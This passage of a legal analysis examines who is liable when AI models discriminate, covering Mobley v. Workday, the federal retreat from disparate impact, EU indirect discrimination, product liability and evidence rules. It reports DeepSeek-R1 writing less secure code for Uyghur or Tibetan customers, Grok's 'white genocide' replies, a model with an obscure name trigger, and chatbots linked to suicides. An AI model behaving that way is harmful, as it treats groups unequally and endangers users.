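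In January 2026, Lin said evidence suggested the claimants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* On 1 June, Law360 reported a ruling that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the claimants will have to build their statistics from other records.

On 22 June, Lin allowed most of an amended complaint to proceed. Workday had argued that California's employment discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. She disagreed, because the claimants alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* adds that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct while carrying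 out an employer's functions.

In the same ruling, Lin allowed a claim to proceed that the software detects disability through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. One claimant has asthma and has survived cancer. If a model learned to mark applicants down for such gaps, it could exclude people who had taken time off for treatment, even if it never received their medical details. However, Workday had objected only that the claimant added this theory without permission, so Lin did not have to decide whether it was sound. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for procedural reasons and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring.

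Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it does not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law. That issue could still decide a large part of the case, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the law's disparate impact provision protects only existing employees.

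None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. On a motion to dismiss, the court considers whether the claimant would have a case if everything in the complaint were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But the claimants have reached this stage without having to say whether Workday gave an instruction, used skewed data or sold a model that generalised badly.

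### The federal retreat

While the *Mobley* case has moved forward, the federal government has withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that he also directed agencies to reconsider pending cases and explore whether federal law could override state protections. The EEOC and the Justice Department have since dropped the theory from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

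In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact part of its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Private claimants had been unable to sue under that part since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional.

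Three days later, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concluded that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not allow disparate impact claims. The Office relied on the law's wording, which only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, while the laws on employment, age and housing discrimination contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect". In 2018 the Office had advised informally that an agency could reasonably read the credit law to include disparate impact, but courts no longer defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations as they did then. The Supreme Court has never decided the point, and some lower courts have allowed such claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also changed its credit rules in April 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises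 lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment but keep doing disparate impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

This matters for AI lending because a model can find proxies that nobody chose. Banks and colleagues describe a model that never receives applicants' race but learns that people who shop at certain retailers or live in certain areas are more likely to default. The Office accepts that a lender who deliberately picks a neutral factor as a stand-in for race discriminates intentionally. But if the model found the factor by itself, the Office's reading would leave the applicant without a claim under the credit law.

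On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports. It also abandoned a former commissioner's proposal to use its power over unfair business practices as a "gap-filler" against discrimination across almost the whole economy. The commission explained in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that Congress wrote discrimination laws for particular sectors and had not made the FTC a general civil rights regulator. The power over unfair practices might have covered a coding assistant, which falls outside most of the sector laws.

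The EEOC is moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, though they have lasted longer than the Justice Department's opinion might suggest. The EEOC sent its proposal to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines, but OPM has already removed them from its own hiring rules. The EEOC also voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

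### The Justice Department's argument and its critics

Almost every hiring criterion affects some groups more than others. The Department argues that an employer that fears a lawsuit over the difference can protect itself most easily by selecting the groups at equal rates, which means taking race into account. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination. The Office argues that the Constitution forbids the government from pushing private employers into decisions that the government could not lawfully make itself.

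The Office reads the disparate impact provision as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). It doesn't conclude that the whole provision is void. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be job related. The claimant must offer facts showing causation from the first complaint on. She must also prove that an alternative would work just as well, and she loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

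This would make the cause important again. If a model developed a bias without anyone's knowledge, the bias is poor evidence of the employer's intent and so falls outside the law's purpose as the Office sees it. A claimant might still win by showing that the employer refused a repair that had no drawbacks, since the Office treats that as a sign of intent. But if the model scores job skills, the employer would probably benefit from the presumption that tests are job related, even if nobody could explain the scores.

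The text of the 1991 Act is a serious obstacle to this reading. Congress stated that it was codifying the meaning of business necessity in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, and *Griggs* required a significant relationship to job performance. Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress considered too lenient, held that an insubstantial justification was not enough. Title VII also requires the employer to prove its justification, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in its favour. A court can adopt a narrow reading to avoid a constitutional problem only if the statute's words allow it.

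Critics also reply that the doctrine protects merit. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the doctrine's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Without the doctrine, she warns, AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center (2026) likewise counts AI résumé reviews among the policies that exclude workers for reasons unrelated to ability. Banks and colleagues add that proving intent is often unworkable for complex AI systems, which leaves disparate impact as the main legal framework for the disparities those systems produce.

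The Department's worry about race-conscious decisions has some merit, but how much depends on the repair. If an employer keeps adjusting a cut-off until each racial group gets its share of jobs, the comparison with New Haven is fair. If the employer removes the direction for race from a model that had been responding to applicants' names, it stops the model from using race, which is close to what the Department says it wants. Many real cases will fall between these two. For instance, an employer might choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, and Banks and colleagues fear that the Supreme Court's view of equal protection could threaten even that choice.

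For now, the opinion has limited legal force. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can reverse it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns that employers can still be liable under Title VII, but predicts that defendants will use the Department's arguments in court. A company that stopped checking its hiring model in June 2026 would therefore take a considerable risk.

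### What private suits and state laws still allow

People can still bring their own disparate impact suits over employment and housing, because neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute. The loss of federal enforcement matters mainly because individual applicants rarely know that a model rejected them, let alone how other applicants fared. An agency could demand that data before suing, while a private claimant usually needs a plausible case before obtaining it.

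State law has become more important as a result. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and regulations in force since October 2025 expressly apply it to automated hiring systems. After the June ruling in *Mobley*, the Act may also protect people outside California if the vendor screens them from within the state. In December 2025, New York amended its Human Rights Law to confirm that employees and applicants can bring disparate impact claims. The same month, New Jersey adopted detailed rules that cover employment, housing, credit, public accommodations and contracting, and discuss automated decision tools.

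### Coverage outside jobs and housing

DeepSeek-R1's customers are a hard case because no one was hiring them, renting them a home or lending them money. The table gives the main position in each setting.

| Setting | US federal disparate impact claims | EU indirect discrimination claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Race, religion, sex, age and disability | The same traits |
| Housing | Race, religion, sex and disability | Ethnicity and sex |
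| Credit | Disputed | Ethnicity and sex |
| Other services, such as a coding assistant | Probably none for race or religion | Ethnicity and sex |

Section 1981 covers all contracts, including those for software, but the Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982) that it forbids only intentional discrimination. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on public accommodations, protects religion as well as race, which could help Falun Gong practitioners. But it lists places such as hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and theatres, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to online services. The Supreme Court also hasn't decided whether Title II allows disparate impact claims. California's Unruh Act covers all kinds of businesses, but it requires intent for claims based on race or religion.

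Within the United States, a disparate impact claim over a coding assistant may be strongest in New Jersey, because the state's rules on contracting could apply to a company that supplies software on worse terms to one group. A claimant would have to persuade a court that insecure code counts as worse terms and that a neutral practice caused it. If R1 responds to the word "Uyghur" itself, the practice is arguably not neutral, and the claim would look more like one of disparate treatment.

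### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law fills part of this gap. Under the Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the practice if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive's rules on goods and services would normally cover a coding assistant on general sale.

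Suppose a developer's filter blocks every request that mentions a politically sensitive region. The filter names no ethnic group, but it would affect Uyghurs and Tibetans far more than other customers. The developer might say it was complying with Chinese censorship rules. It would then have to show that it needed to apply the filter to customers in Europe to comply, which would be difficult if it could run a separate version of the service there.

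The *CHEZ* case on electricity meters shows how strict the test can be. The company said it had placed the meters out of reach to prevent tampering and theft. The Court of Justice accepted that these aims could be legitimate, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether a milder measure would work, and to weigh the residents' interest in reading their own meters. The question about milder measures resembles the American search for a less discriminatory alternative. But an EU court also asks whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim, so a company can lose even if no equally effective alternative exists.

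The claimant still has to connect the practice to an ethnic group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The Court of Justice found no discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself determine ethnicity and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group. A customer who got worse code because the prompt mentioned Tibet would have a better argument, since a rule about Tibet mostly affects one group.

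Many of the customers in CrowdStrike's tests were organisations rather than individuals. The directive's preamble leaves it to member states to protect organisations that suffer because of their members' ethnicity, "where appropriate" and in line with national traditions. A Uyghur community centre that received insecure code might therefore have a claim in one country but not in another.

Falun Gong practitioners depend on national law for a different reason. The EU's general ban on religious discrimination covers only employment and related areas. The European Commission proposed extending it to goods and services in 2008, but the member states have not reached the unanimous agreement this requires. Some countries go further, including Germany, whose General Equal Treatment Act forbids religious discrimination in contracts that businesses typically offer to many customers on similar terms.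 This could include a subscription to a coding assistant.

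## Treating the model as a defective product

Product liability avoids some of these gaps. It makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, whatever the sector and whoever the victim. In principle the claim concerns the condition of the product, so the claimant doesn't have to prove what anyone intended or how the defect arose. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she won although she couldn't say what had gone wrong at the plant. Someone harmed by a model's insecure code might likewise test the weights and show that they produce dangerous code, without establishing whether an order, skewed data or model inference was responsible.

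This advantage has limits. US law defines some defects partly by what the manufacturer intended or could have done differently, so some of the model's history still matters. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, while people who suffer discrimination more often lose money or opportunities.

### What counts as a defect

US product liability is mostly state law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It describes three kinds of defect:

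- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A **design defect** exists if a **reasonable alternative design** would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- A **warning defect** exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

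Courts judge designs by two main tests. Under the **consumer-expectation test**, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the **risk-utility test**, courts weigh the harm that a safer design would prevent against that design's cost and any loss of usefulness. The Restatement favours risk-utility and normally requires the claimant to prove an alternative design. Some states rely on consumer expectations, and California allows either test. However, California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer-expectation test suits only cases that a jury can judge from everyday experience.

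A customer who mentions that a website is for a Uyghur group surely doesn't expect to get worse code because of it. But ordinary users may not have a clear idea of how often AI-written code contains flaws, and R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time even when the prompt named no customer. A jury could easily use everyday experience to judge a members' page that anyone can open, but it would struggle to judge a difference of a few percentage points that way.

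The risk-utility test can handle such a difference. Suppose, using mostly invented figures, that a developer could remove a gap in code security for $200,000. Customers from the affected group use the model to build 10,000 websites, and naming the group makes an extra 8.2% of them vulnerable, the gap CrowdStrike reported. If attackers exploit 1% of those 820 sites and each attack costs $50,000, the repair would prevent $410,000 of harm. The model is therefore probably defective without it. If the gap is only the 4.4 points that Tibet may account for, the repair would prevent $220,000 of harm, barely more than the repair's cost. If the group built only 1,000 websites, even the larger gap would cause just $41,000 of harm, and the developer could defend leaving it alone. The test therefore protects small minorities least, whereas discrimination law protects groups of any size.

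### How the three causes fit

| Cause | Manufacturing defect | Design defect | Warning defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Weak if management gave the order, stronger if an employee acted without permission | Strong, because the company could have left the order out | Strong for the ordered behaviour, weaker for side effects |
| Skewed data | Weak, unless the wrong data got in by mistake | Depends on whether better data or a repair was available | Depends on whether the company should have found the gap |
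| Model inference | Arguable if the model departs from a written specification | Depends on whether a repair was available | Depends on whether the company should have found the gap |

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. This would be the most useful finding for a claimant, because the company is liable even if it took care, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. But if managers ordered the discrimination, the model is what the company intended. An employee's secret change would be a departure from the intended design, as it was for Grok if xAI's account of the "white genocide" replies is true.

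The claimant could argue that the developer's written behaviour specification is the intended design, and that a model which treats Uyghurs worse departs from it and so has a manufacturing defect. The developer would reply that every copy has the same weights, and that it chose to release those weights. This is a good reply, because manufacturing defects usually affect only some units. It isn't conclusive, because the Restatement compares the product with its intended design, not with other units. The claimant's argument would be strongest if the specification expressly promised equal treatment.

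A design-defect claim suits all three causes better. If the cause was an order, the alternative design is to leave the order out, which is usually easy. If it was skewed data or the model's inference, the claimant could point to Karvonen and Marks's edit of hiring models or Hirundo's edit of Qwen3-Coder. But the alternative must have been feasible when the company distributed the product. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before anyone had published either result, and could argue that neither repair was available. The claimant would then do better to propose an older, simpler method, such as testing the model with different group names and adding training examples where it did badly.

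A company normally has to warn only about risks that it knew of or should have foreseen. CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025, after DeepSeek released the original weights, so they cannot prove that DeepSeek knew of the problem at that time, but they could help prove that it knew before later releases. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. For example, a software firm that knew the customer's name could affect the code might leave the name out of the prompt. But a job applicant rejected by a model never sees the vendor's warnings, and could not have avoided the model anyway.

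### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

The rule that comes closest to dispensing with the cause is the **malfunction doctrine**, in section 3 of the Restatement. A court may infer that a product defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if two conditions hold:

1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect.
2. Causes other than a defect present at the time of sale were not solely responsible.

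The doctrine helps claimants when the product no longer exists or is too complicated to diagnose. It mostly concerns manufacturing defects, but under the Restatement's commentary it can also cover a design that fails in an obvious way, as when the wings fall off a new aeroplane in normal flight. Courts have applied similar reasoning to software. In 2013 a federal court in California refused to throw out a lawsuit over a Toyota that had allegedly accelerated by itself, even though the claimant's experts couldn't identify the exact software fault.

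A statistical difference between groups fits the doctrine badly, because the difference is a property of many answers, while the doctrine concerns one incident. R1 wrote vulnerable code for every kind of customer, so a Tibetan customer with a flawed program might have received the same flaw under any other name. If naming the group never improves an answer, the share of flawed answers that the name caused is:

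share = 1 − (rate without the name / rate with the name)

For the Tibetan control system, the share of flaws attributable to naming the group is 1 − 19/27.2, or 30%. If the right comparison is the 22.8% flaw rate for control systems with no group named, the share is only 16%. Even for Islamic State, it is 46%. Naming the group is the more likely cause of any one flaw only if it more than doubles the flaw rate. The refusals easily meet the equivalent threshold. If R1 refused 5% of comparable requests for other customers, the Falun Gong label would account for 89% of the refusals. But a refusal to write code rarely injures anyone or damages anything.

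The doctrine fits better if the claimant treats the flaw itself as the malfunction. Members' pages that don't check who has logged in have failed at their basic purpose, whoever ordered them, so the claimant would not need to compare groups. The developer would probably answer that AI-written code often contains flaws and that competent programmers review it, so a flaw doesn't show that the model is defective. The strength of that answer would depend on the flaw and on how the company had advertised the model.

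A counterfactual test on the customer's exact request can still help the claimant meet the second condition. If the model omits the login check far more often when the request includes the word "Uyghur", the rest of the request can't explain the difference. The claimant would also need a saved copy of the original answer to show that nobody removed the check later.

### Whether an AI model is a product in US law

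All of this assumes that a model is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants said that the app was a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted, with qualifications, that it was a product.

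The older Restatement, which Florida follows, gives cars and water heaters as examples of products but does not define the term. The newer one defines products as tangible goods and includes other items if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state let product claims proceed over particular features of several platforms.

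Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material. The Florida court held that the app was a product for claims arising from design defects like these, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her claim that the company had failed to warn of the dangers also survived.

Code is hard to place on either side of this line. A complaint about insecure code concerns what the model wrote, but the harm comes from what the code does when it runs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a mushroom guide was not a product, although two readers had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. But the court suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. That suggestion would help the owner of an insecure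 website. It might also help a rejected applicant, since an employer uses a hiring score to sort people, not for its ideas. R1's refusals, however, are closer to expression.

The cause matters again if the developer claims a right to free speech. The defendants in *Garcia* did, and the court was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. It relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett contrasted a program that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI system that makes the decision itself. On that reasoning, a developer that told its model to avoid Falun Gong would have a better free-speech defence than one whose model learned to avoid it without being told to. Such a defence has some precedent. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by democracy activists whose writings the Chinese search engine Baidu had left out of its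 US results, ruling that choosing what to show was protected speech.

No appeals court will rule on these questions in *Garcia*. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, according to the National Law Review, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had settled this and similar lawsuits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a trend in which courts look at how software functions instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

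The litigation has since moved to ChatGPT. In February 2026 a California judge brought together many of the lawsuits over it in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In one, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let another death case proceed alongside the state ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the dispute was over the overlap between the courts, so the ruling doesn't help settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

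OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three Florida lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These cases all concern deaths or injuries, and none appears to test whether unequal treatment of a group is a product defect.

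### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by passing the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective products. Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced it with Senator Dick Durbin, compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

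The bill would make several of the arguments above unnecessary. Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so skewed data and model inference would both count as design. A claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", as an order to write worse code for an ethnic group might be. "Harm" would include physical injury, financial injury and some emotional distress.

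The bill also contains the malfunction doctrine in almost the Restatement's words, but applies it to claims that the developer was careless. Even if a court inferred a defect, the claimant could therefore still have to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care. This may be a drafting slip, because the bill has a separate provision on strict liability, where care is no defence. The bill is also unclear about whether community groups can sue. Its definition of a claimant covers organisations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general.

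The bill was still at the first stage in August 2026, and PolicyRisk lists two more sponsors who joined in March. If it passes, it would apply to lawsuits filed afterwards, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the National Law Review. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a newer effort by senators of both parties to create civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, mainly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents.

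### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers download or use online. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. R1's original weights are older than that, so they remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if a company substantially modifies an older model and markets it after the 2026 date, the new directive will treat that company as the manufacturer of a new model.

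Free and open-source software is excluded if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. Information is also excluded, including "the mere source code of software". A claimant harmed by insecure code should therefore identify the model or the finished website as the defective product, not the text of the code.

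A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of its intended users and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. They don't require an alternative design, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Recital 32, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that its model's prejudice arose on its own.

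The **state-of-the-art defence** excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. A developer doesn't meet this test just by showing that it can't explain why its model treats a group worse, because the defect itself must have been undiscoverable. A few thousand prompts can reveal a large gap in how a model treats different groups. The defence is more plausible for a behaviour with an obscure trigger, like the model that answered in German only for a user called Michael. If the company still hosts or updates the model, the relevant knowledge includes whatever researchers discover while the model remains in its control. Member states may restrict the defence for particular types of product.

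DeepSeek might also try the defence for defects that result from compliance with legal requirements, arguing that Chinese law made it censor its model. The directive doesn't specify whose law counts, but a European court would probably be reluctant to let foreign censorship rules lower the safety of products sold in Europe. Also, no known Chinese rule requires insecure code.

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). A claimant should check that the relevant country has done so, because a directive alone does not give one private party rights against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state. The new national laws must include duties to disclose evidence and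 presumptions that help claimants prove a defect.

### Which losses count

Claimants are most likely to fail because of the kind of loss they have suffered. Under the US economic-loss rule, a person generally can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that ships' operators could not recover repair costs or lost income in a product liability claim under maritime law, because the faulty turbines had damaged only themselves. The idea is that businesses can deal with such losses in their contracts. Lost wages are recoverable if they result from an injury to the claimant, because the injury itself is covered.

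The EU rule has a similar effect. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property that people use only for work is excluded, and so are data they use even partly for work. Recital 24 confirms that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not "by themselves" trigger liability. A person who suffers discrimination can therefore claim only if it leads to one of the listed kinds of damage.

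Suppose a software firm uses a model to build a website for a Uyghur community centre. The model leaves out the login check, and an attacker copies the members' names, addresses and bank details. The model and website both reached the market after 9 December 2026. The table applies if the claimant can prove that the defect caused each loss.

| Loss | US product liability | EU Product Liability Directive |
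|---|---|---|
| The centre pays to rebuild the website | No | No, because the centre is not an individual |
| A member loses money through fraud | Usually not | No |
| A member loses her privacy | Usually not | No |
| The attacker deletes a member's family photographs | Uncertain, since data may not count as property | Yes, if she has to pay to restore them |
| A member develops an anxiety disorder | Usually not without physical injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
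| Someone finds a member through the leaked address and assaults him | Yes, if this was foreseeable | Yes |

Under the EU rules, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. But neither system covers the most common losses from a data breach, which are fraud and the loss of privacy. The members could seek compensation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but normally from the organisation responsible for their data, which here is the community centre. In the United States, an ordinary negligence claim may work better. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue their employer for negligence over stolen data, even though their losses were purely financial. Florida's Supreme Court had limited the economic-loss rule to product liability cases in 2013.

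None of the claims in the table requires proof that the model treated Uyghurs worse than anyone else. If the missing login check makes the model or website defective, a football fan club whose website had the same flaw would have the same claim. Not having to prove worse treatment makes the case easier to win, but the judgment would compensate for the insecure code without addressing the discrimination.

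The rejected job applicant has a weaker claim because she lost a salary, which both systems treat as a purely financial loss. She also didn't buy or use the hiring model, but that alone doesn't bar her from suing, because US courts generally let foreseeable bystanders sue over defective products and the EU directive protects any injured individual. It is also doubtful that an unfair score makes a model unsafe. Recital 30 of the directive distinguishes a product's safety from its fitness for use, and a tool that misjudges applicants seems more unfit than unsafe.

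Suppose she is in the EU, the job would have paid €40,000 a year, and the rejection leads to diagnosed depression. She pays €2,000 for therapy and loses €6,000 in wages from her existing job while she is ill. If a court accepted that the model was defective and had caused her illness, she could recover the €8,000, and perhaps something for her suffering if national law allows it. She could not recover the €40,000, because she lost it through the rejection, not the illness. In the United States she would probably recover nothing under product liability law, although the AI LEAD Act would let her claim lost pay as a financial injury if she could also prove a defect. Employment discrimination law already compensates for lost pay, so she would normally do better to use that law.

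## Who must prove the cause, and who must open the records

In most civil claims, the claimant must prove that the defendant caused the harm, and loses if the cause stays unknown. This matters for AI models because the company usually holds most of the evidence. A lighter duty, the **burden of production**, only requires a party to offer some evidence on a point, as an employer does when it gives its reason for a decision under *McDonnell Douglas*.

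Several rules improve the claimant's position, some much more than others:

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Res ipsa loquitur (US negligence claims) | Harm that rarely happens without negligence, from a source the defendant controlled | The jury may infer negligence |
| *Ybarra v. Spangard* (California) | Several defendants controlled what happened to an unconscious patient | Each defendant has to explain its conduct |
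| Rule 37(e) (US federal courts) | A party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit | The judge can make up for the loss, or presume the worst if the party meant to hide the records |
| EU equality directives | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | The company has to prove that it did not discriminate |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | Undisclosed evidence, a breached safety rule, an obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty of proof | The court presumes a defect, and in some cases causation, unless the company disproves it |

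### Harm that suggests negligence

**Res ipsa loquitur** is Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a passer-by, who did not know why it fell. The English court let him win because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. In most US states, the doctrine lets a jury infer negligence but doesn't oblige it to. In California, the defendant has to produce evidence that it was careful, and if it does, the claimant still has the burden of proof.

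This doctrine is hard to apply to a bias in a model's weights, because careful developers' models can be biased too. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made eight of ten developers' models less likely to call back older applicants. The doctrine also requires the defendant to have controlled the source of the harm, which is hard to show for open weights that other companies can alter.

The doctrine better fits a sudden failure in a hosted service. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, xAI controlled the service, and a company that checked changes to its prompts would probably have prevented the failure. But the doctrine only helps to prove negligence, not the intent that a disparate treatment claim requires.

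*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the doctrine to a claimant who couldn't say which of several people had injured him. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a damaged shoulder. California's Supreme Court held that the doctors and nurses who were in charge of him while he was unconscious could all be required to explain what had happened. At the later trial, the staff testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge found all the defendants liable.

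A rejected job applicant knows about as little of what happened inside a hiring model as Ybarra knew of his operation. However, many courts limit the rule to patients, who have placed themselves in the defendants' care. The court in Ybarra's case also suspected that someone in the operating theatre knew what had gone wrong and was keeping quiet, whereas perhaps nobody knows why a model is biased.

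### Lost records

A company in the United States has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if electronic records are lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss damages the claimant's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to make up for it, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company, only if the company meant to keep the records from the other side. Before 2015, some courts also presumed that lost records were unfavourable when the company had only been negligent.

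The rule gives little help to a claimant who complains late. If a developer deletes old checkpoints to save storage before anyone has objected to its model, it has probably broken no duty to preserve them. Someone who suspects discrimination should therefore write early to both developer and deployer and name the records to keep: the model version, prompt history, logs, checkpoints, rater instructions and test results. EEOC regulations separately require employers to keep application records for a year and, if someone files a charge, until the case ends.

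Evidence can disappear even during a lawsuit. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an example from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI gave the plaintiffs' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, one machine lost their programs and search results. The New York Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said the plaintiffs had misused the machine. The court also ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations with ChatGPT, including those they had deleted.

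### The shift in EU discrimination law

The EU's equality directives go much further than any of these US rules. Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate, so it loses if the court is still unsure, whereas a US employer in the same position would win. The directives on employment and on equality between men and women contain the same rule.

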